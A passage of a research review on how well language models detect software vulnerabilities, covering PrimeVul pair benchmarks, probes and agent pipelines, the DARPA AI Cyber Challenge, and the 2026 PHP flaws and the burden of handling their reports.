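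### Information that does not reach the verdict

Missing context could explain the low scores if no reader could tell the vulnerable version of a function from the repaired one by their text alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a function. They fitted the weights on labelled pairs from other projects, then counted how often the probe gave the vulnerable version a higher score than the repaired one, which would happen half the time by chance.

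For six open models, the probe ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly, while the models' own verdicts, scored the same way, ranked 50% to 57% correctly. This comparison is misleading because repairs usually add code. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable does better than the probe. But the activations do contain information beyond length and vocabulary. Among pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%, the probe ranked a median of 78% correctly across 67 models, while a similar classifier that used only word frequencies ranked 64% correctly.

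The information the probe found in the models may not reflect an understanding of the flaw. When the repair removed code instead of adding it, the probe's accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance, so it may only have learned to recognize added safety checks. Ranking two versions of a function is also easier than judging one alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test whether the models use this information when they answer.

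Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, took on the harder task of judging one function at a time. They trained a larger probe on PrimeVul's training pairs and tested it on all 435 test pairs, using three recent open models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The probe labelled both functions correctly in 20% to 22% of pairs and both incorrectly in only 2% to 3%. Its accuracy over all functions was 59% to 60%, 7 to 9 points higher than that of the same models' direct yes-or-no answers. The input included notes on the surrounding code, but removing them made no significant difference in validation.

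This result supports the view that a function's text contains some usable evidence that the models' direct verdicts don't reflect. The amount is modest, since the probe still flagged about 40% of the repaired functions. Lbath and Amini suggest that this probe captures the vulnerability itself, but they did not check whether it fails on repairs that remove code, as the linear probe does.

### Pipelines that prepare the verdict in several steps

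Other teams have tried to improve the model's verdict by making it do more work first. VulTrial stages a mock trial in which four GPT-4o agents play a security researcher, the code's author, a moderator and a review board. It got 81 of the 435 pairs right, or 18.6%, but in another 50 it labeled the vulnerable function safe and the patched one vulnerable.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VulTriage*, reported 147 correct pairs, or 34%, with the same model, GPT-4o. Their system gives the model three things besides the code: a description of the order in which statements run and how data moves between them, matching entries from the CWE catalogue, and a summary of what the function does. The summary seems to matter most. On a sample of 131 pairs, leaving it out reduced the correct pairs from 55 to 42 and raised the reversed pairs from 3 to 18.

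Two teams then ran VulTriage on other models. Lbath and Amini used the released code and got between 14% and 26% of pairs right. They could not replicate the GPT-4o result.

| Method | Model | Correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | GPT-4o | 9.2% | 6.7% | 2.5 |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 11.5% | 7.1 |
| VulTriage, published | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 6.7% | 27.1 |
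| VulTriage, rerun | GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | 7.6% | 18.4 |
| VulTriage, rerun | Qwen3.8-27B | 16.1% | 8.3% | 7.8 |
| VulTriage, rerun | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 14.0% | 6.9% | 7.1 |
| REVA's probe | GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.3% | 2.3% | 20.0 |

Kaniewski and colleagues tried VulTriage on 22 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, rather than rerunning it on GPT-4o. Only five models produced enough readable verdicts to score, and they got between 6% and 21% of pairs right. Of the five retrieval-based systems compared on PrimeVul's pairs, Vul-RAG, which looks up the causes and fixes of earlier vulnerabilities, did best, with a top result of 22%. Another system, GRACE, had an F1 of 67% with Llama 3.1 8B and got no pairs right, because the model flagged nearly everything as vulnerable.

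So a pipeline can do better than a plain prompt, but its score depends heavily on the model it uses. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, reported a higher score, 40% of pairs correct, for three agents that reason in different ways and debate when they disagree. Neither of the two reruns tested this system. They credit the debate, which settled 389 of 542 disagreements (72%) correctly, whereas majority voting would have settled about 9%. The 9% figure is odd because, if each agent simply answers yes or no, the lone dissenter must have been right about 91% of the time, and siding with the dissenter would have worked better than the debate. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, reported 122 correct pairs, or 28%, for agents that can also read the rest of the repository.

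### The 64% result and its hints

The highest score on these pairs is far above all of these. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, reported 275 correct pairs out of 427, or 64%, with small open models of 9 and 14 billion parameters. (They dropped eight pairs because of formatting errors.) Their system works in three steps:

1. One agent receives both versions of the function, the CVE description and the developers' commit message, and cuts each version down to the lines that matter for the flaw.
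2. Another agent reads the two shortened versions, again with the CVE description and commit message, and writes a "behavioural contract", a short list of requirements that the repaired code meets and the vulnerable code breaks.
3. A third agent receives one shortened version and the contract, and decides whether the code complies.

For the TensorFlow function, such a contract might require the function to return an error before dividing if `num_splits` is zero. The third agent then only has to look for that check. This system has therefore been given much of the answer, whereas in an ordinary test on pairs the model isn't told what the flaw is or what the repair changed.

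Wang and Huang deny that this is leakage, arguing that the third agent never sees the other version of the function and that in practice a contract could come from a project's security policy or existing tests. But the contract contains what the second agent learned by comparing the two versions, and a policy written before anyone knew about the flaw would have to anticipate the right requirement. When Wang and Huang withheld the contract, the score fell to 85 of 427 pairs, or 19.9%, even though the first agent had still used the repair to choose which lines to keep. The 64% therefore measures how well a model checks code against a known requirement. This could help find unrepaired copies of a known flaw, but it is a different task from detecting an unknown one.

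Kaniewski and colleagues deliberately produced a similar jump. They filled Vul-RAG's knowledge base with descriptions generated from the test pairs, so the right explanation was always available. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's share of correct pairs rose from 22% to 66%. The average across all the models was 51%, and the best model reached 73%.

In these experiments, the models still failed on many pairs when they had a description of the flaw, so missing information is not the only problem. Wang and Huang's third agent approved 60 vulnerable functions. One of them, from PHP, contains a loop that runs while an unsigned number is at least zero. An unsigned number can never be negative, so the condition is always true and protects nothing, but the agent accepted it as a boundary check.

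Some of the remaining errors come from the test. Wang and Huang read the 97 repaired functions that their agent rejected and found that 17 of its objections were genuine security concerns. In a repaired function from the emulator QEMU, a developer wrote in a comment that the code does not yet detect a buffer that is too short, which was the agent's objection. Wang and Huang also found ten cases in the test pairs where very similar code from the same project has opposite labels. In the clearest case, the same text of `gen_assignment`, a function in the programming language mruby, is labeled as repaired for one CVE and as vulnerable for a later one, so no detector that sees only the function can match both labels.

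## Systems that search whole programs, and what this means for cyber defence

Someone looking for flaws in a program can examine more than one function. They can open other files, build the program and try inputs on it. AI systems that search whole programs can do the same, so their task differs from PrimeVul's in four ways.

| | Single-function test | Whole-program search |
|---|---|---|
| What the system sees | One function | The whole repository |
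| What it can do | Read | Read, build and run the program |
| What it returns | "Vulnerable" or "benign" | A report, ideally with an input that triggers the flaw |
| How people check the answer | Against a label | By running the program on that input |

A model can therefore do badly on single functions and still be useful in a search. Every wrong answer counts against it in a test on pairs, but in a search it can guess wrongly many times about where a flaw is, as long as it tests each guess and reports only those that make the program fail.

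### Tests that add context but do not run code

Since so many flaws depend on code outside the function, showing a model that code might help it. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, tested this with four inexpensive models on known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. Each model saw a vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. For C, the models flagged these shares of the functions:

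| Model | Function alone | With called functions | With callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.5% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 51.0% | 68.8% |

The columns cover different functions, because Lira and colleagues could not find callers or called functions for all of them. But GPT-4.1 Mini also did worse with added context when tested on the same functions. Across the three languages, it flagged 73.8% of 237 functions when it saw them alone and 54.0% when it also saw the functions they call. GPT-5 Mini fell from 87.8% to 77.0% on 213 functions when it also saw their callers. The other comparisons with and without context showed no significant difference.

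These results do not show that context makes models worse at detection, because every function in the test was vulnerable. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. GPT-4.1 Mini may have missed more flaws because the extra code made them harder to detect, or it may have become less likely to call any code vulnerable. The second change would also reduce false alarms, which the study could not measure without benign functions.

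The same gap makes Haiku's 98% hard to interpret, although its explanations suggest that it was not flagging functions indiscriminately. One reviewer graded 251 explanations that Haiku wrote from the function alone, and judged that 243 gave the right type, location and cause of the flaw. This is surprising because Risse, Liu and Böhme found that nobody could confirm such flaws from the function alone. Haiku's training data may have included the public CVE reports, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge. Pointing to a suspicious line is also easier than establishing that no caller makes it safe, and Haiku might have given the same explanation for the repaired version.

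JitVul, a benchmark built from 879 of PrimeVul's CVEs, does include the repaired versions. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, matched each version of a function with the repository as it stood at that point. They compared three set-ups:

- The model sees only the function.
- The prompt also includes the five callers and called functions whose text is most similar to it.
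- The model works as an agent, which can look up callers, called functions and definitions as it goes, but cannot run any code.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got these shares of pairs right:

| Prompt | Function alone | With five related functions | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| Step by step | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| With worked examples | 4.4% | 2.4% | 18.9% |
| Step by step, with examples | 17.6% | 18.8% | 18.9% |

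Most of the jump from 1% to 17.6% probably comes from reasoning, not from access to the repository. The agent reasons before it answers, whatever the prompt, but the plain model does so only when asked, so the top row doesn't separate the two effects. When GPT-4o received worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, it got 17.6% of pairs right without seeing any other code. The agent did only about one point better with the same prompt.

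The best result in the study was 20.2%, from an agent using the smaller GPT-4o mini. Yildiz and colleagues also found that reversed pairs tended to increase along with correct ones, so the net gains are smaller than they appear in the table. Peng and colleagues later reached 28.7% on JitVul with their three debating agents, below the 40% they reported on PrimeVul.

JitVul may understate the value of context, because PrimeVul's labelling rules favour flaws with small, local fixes. Even so, letting models read more code has not made their verdicts reliable.

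### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, changed all four conditions in the first table. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects such as curl and Wireshark. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most newly written so that the models could not have memorized them. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. Systems earned more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one.

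DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which would lower these rates to 77% and 61%. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

Finding many of the flaws did not require a language model. A fuzzer is a program that runs software on huge numbers of altered inputs until something fails. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the contest's programs and found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They ran it only on the test programs that could reach a flaw, which made the flaws easier to find.

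The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models, because nearly all the systems already included a similar fuzzer. One team added almost nothing but language models to its fuzzer and found several of the 22. Triggering some of these flaws required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with a form embedded in it, which random changes rarely produce. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change to examine, so it had a strong hint about where to look.

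One part of the contest was close to PrimeVul's task. The organizers sent out 13 warnings like those from code-scanning tools, eight of them valid, and the systems had to judge each one. Two teams relied mainly on a language model's assessment and got 10 and 9 right. Calling every warning valid would have got 8 right. Three other teams mostly waited to give a verdict until they had an input that triggered the flaw described in the warning. Two of their 16 combined verdicts were wrong. Their method could confirm a warning but not dismiss one, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that the code is safe. With only 13 warnings, these differences could easily be chance, but they fit the weak results on single functions.

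Running the program is a less reliable way to check a repair than to check a reported flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, an input that triggered each flaw and asked it for a fix. Of the 53 repairs that passed every automatic test, human reviewers found 20 to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover. Among the teams' own repairs, 84% of those from the winner, Team Atlanta, were correct, compared with 23% of those from Fuzzing Brain.

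The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in ten projects. These flaws are better evidence of how the systems perform on ordinary software than the planted ones, but nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

### Two critical flaws in PHP

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

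The developers' account gives people a larger role. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. The flaw was in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it at the time, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems. The security team could not agree on a fix, and work stalled repeatedly.

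In July 2026 the security company Calif began to audit PHP as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August one of its researchers reported that the old problem could let an attacker take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. From then on, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation. On 24 August Wiz, another security company, reported a further way to exploit the flaw.

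The AI-assisted audits showed how serious this flaw was, which two years of discussion had not done. Just labelling a function vulnerable would probably have changed little, because the developers already suspected a problem and needed a demonstration. Both flaws involve PHP's memory management and error handling, and one depends on what an earlier request left behind, so testing single functions would be a poor way to find them.

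The case is weak evidence of how often such audits succeed, because audits that find nothing rarely make the news. No one knows how many serious flaws remain in PHP, either. The Foundation had already scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it says the full impact of the memory problem became clear only with the later reports. One scan by a strong model therefore does not guarantee that the code is safe.

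### What false alarms cost defenders

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 12 are vulnerable, about the same proportion as in the ten projects that Chakraborty and colleagues studied. If StarCoder2 did as well there as on PrimeVul, with the same 0.5% limit on false positives, it would find one flaw and raise about 50 false alarms.

If the system can run the program, it can discard most of those alarms before a person sees them. Several of the contest's systems used language models and scanning tools to list suspicious places in the code, filtered the list, and then tried to write an input that triggered a flaw at each remaining place. A poor detector can still be useful as the first step of this process, as long as the later steps are reliable and cheap to run.

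The contest's rules encouraged this kind of guessing. A team whose submissions were 50% accurate lost only 6% of its score on that task. The penalty for inaccuracy still dropped the team Theori from second place to third.

Software maintainers have to deal with every report they receive, including those from people who didn't check them first. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that AI tools have made reports much easier to produce and that PHP now gets far more of them. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports, about seven for every CVE, because they did not describe vulnerabilities, repeated earlier reports or could not be reproduced.

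These figures give an idea of the work involved, since the team takes as long to rule out a crash that does not reproduce as to confirm a real bug. The ratio is not a false alarm rate for AI, because the figures include reports that people wrote without AI, and a duplicate may describe a real flaw.

Even a real crash may not be a vulnerability. Some of the closed reports came from fuzzers that ran PHP in ways no live website would. PHP's policy also excludes some kinds of bug, such as those that appear only in non-standard builds. Once an input is found that triggers a bug, someone still has to work out whether an attacker could cause it and what they would gain.

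Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, says that many reports that fail this test still lead to changes that make PHP sturdier and prevent similar reports later. But these reports take up so much time that the PHP Foundation hired a developer to work on them.

PHP's team also uses AI to sort the reports. Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service open only to approved defenders, helps the team check whether a reported flaw is real and identify reports that share a cause. People still make every decision and write or review every fix. This task is closer to what the contest tested than to PrimeVul's pairs, because the system starts from a specific claim and an example it can follow through the code.

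### Two inferences about defence

High scores on older benchmarks were poor evidence that language models could be useful for detecting vulnerable code in practice. Yildiz and colleagues note that good results on Devign and BigVul had suggested they could be, but the same kind of detector did far worse on PrimeVul, which has newer code and better labels. This result does not show that the models are useless.

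Guarding code is also harder than finding some flaws in it. A defender wants to know what share of the flaws a system finds and how much time its false alarms take up. The PHP case provides neither figure. The AI Cyber Challenge provides partial evidence on the first, since seven well-funded systems together missed nine of the 63 planted flaws, some of which were deliberately easy to find.

In the contest, systems built around language models found flaws in whole programs that an ordinary fuzzer missed, and proved them by running the code. These results contradict the inference that PrimeVul shows models cannot find vulnerabilities. Ding and colleagues came close to that inference when they concluded that code language models are inherently unable to find them.

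Better models cannot fully explain the difference, so the task must matter too. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 are newer than the models in the 2025 contest, yet they got only 8% and 9% of PrimeVul's pairs right. Zhang and Chen provide more direct evidence. Their agent triggered most of PrimeVul's flaws by running the programs, although it had the patch to guide it. To measure how much the task matters, researchers would have to test one model on the same flaws in PrimeVul's format and in whole programs it can run, without the patch in either case.

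### Why better detection also helps attackers

Maintainers can use a report that proves a flaw is real to see what to repair, but an attacker who reads it learns that an attack is possible. Attackers also have to deal with false alarms, but they can choose which leads to follow and may need only one to succeed. Maintainers have to consider every report, and their repairs must not break the software for its users.

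Defenders had a head start in the PHP case, but it was difficult to use. Ten weeks passed between Calif's report and the release of the fix. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that word of the flaws leaked shortly before the planned date. Calif mistakenly published a video with further details, which sped up others' efforts to build an attack. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and the internet company Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaws.

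A fix also protects only the people who install it. Security researchers identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them used versions that no longer receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the patch. The discovery may have put those systems in more danger, because attackers now know about flaws that the systems' owners may never fix.
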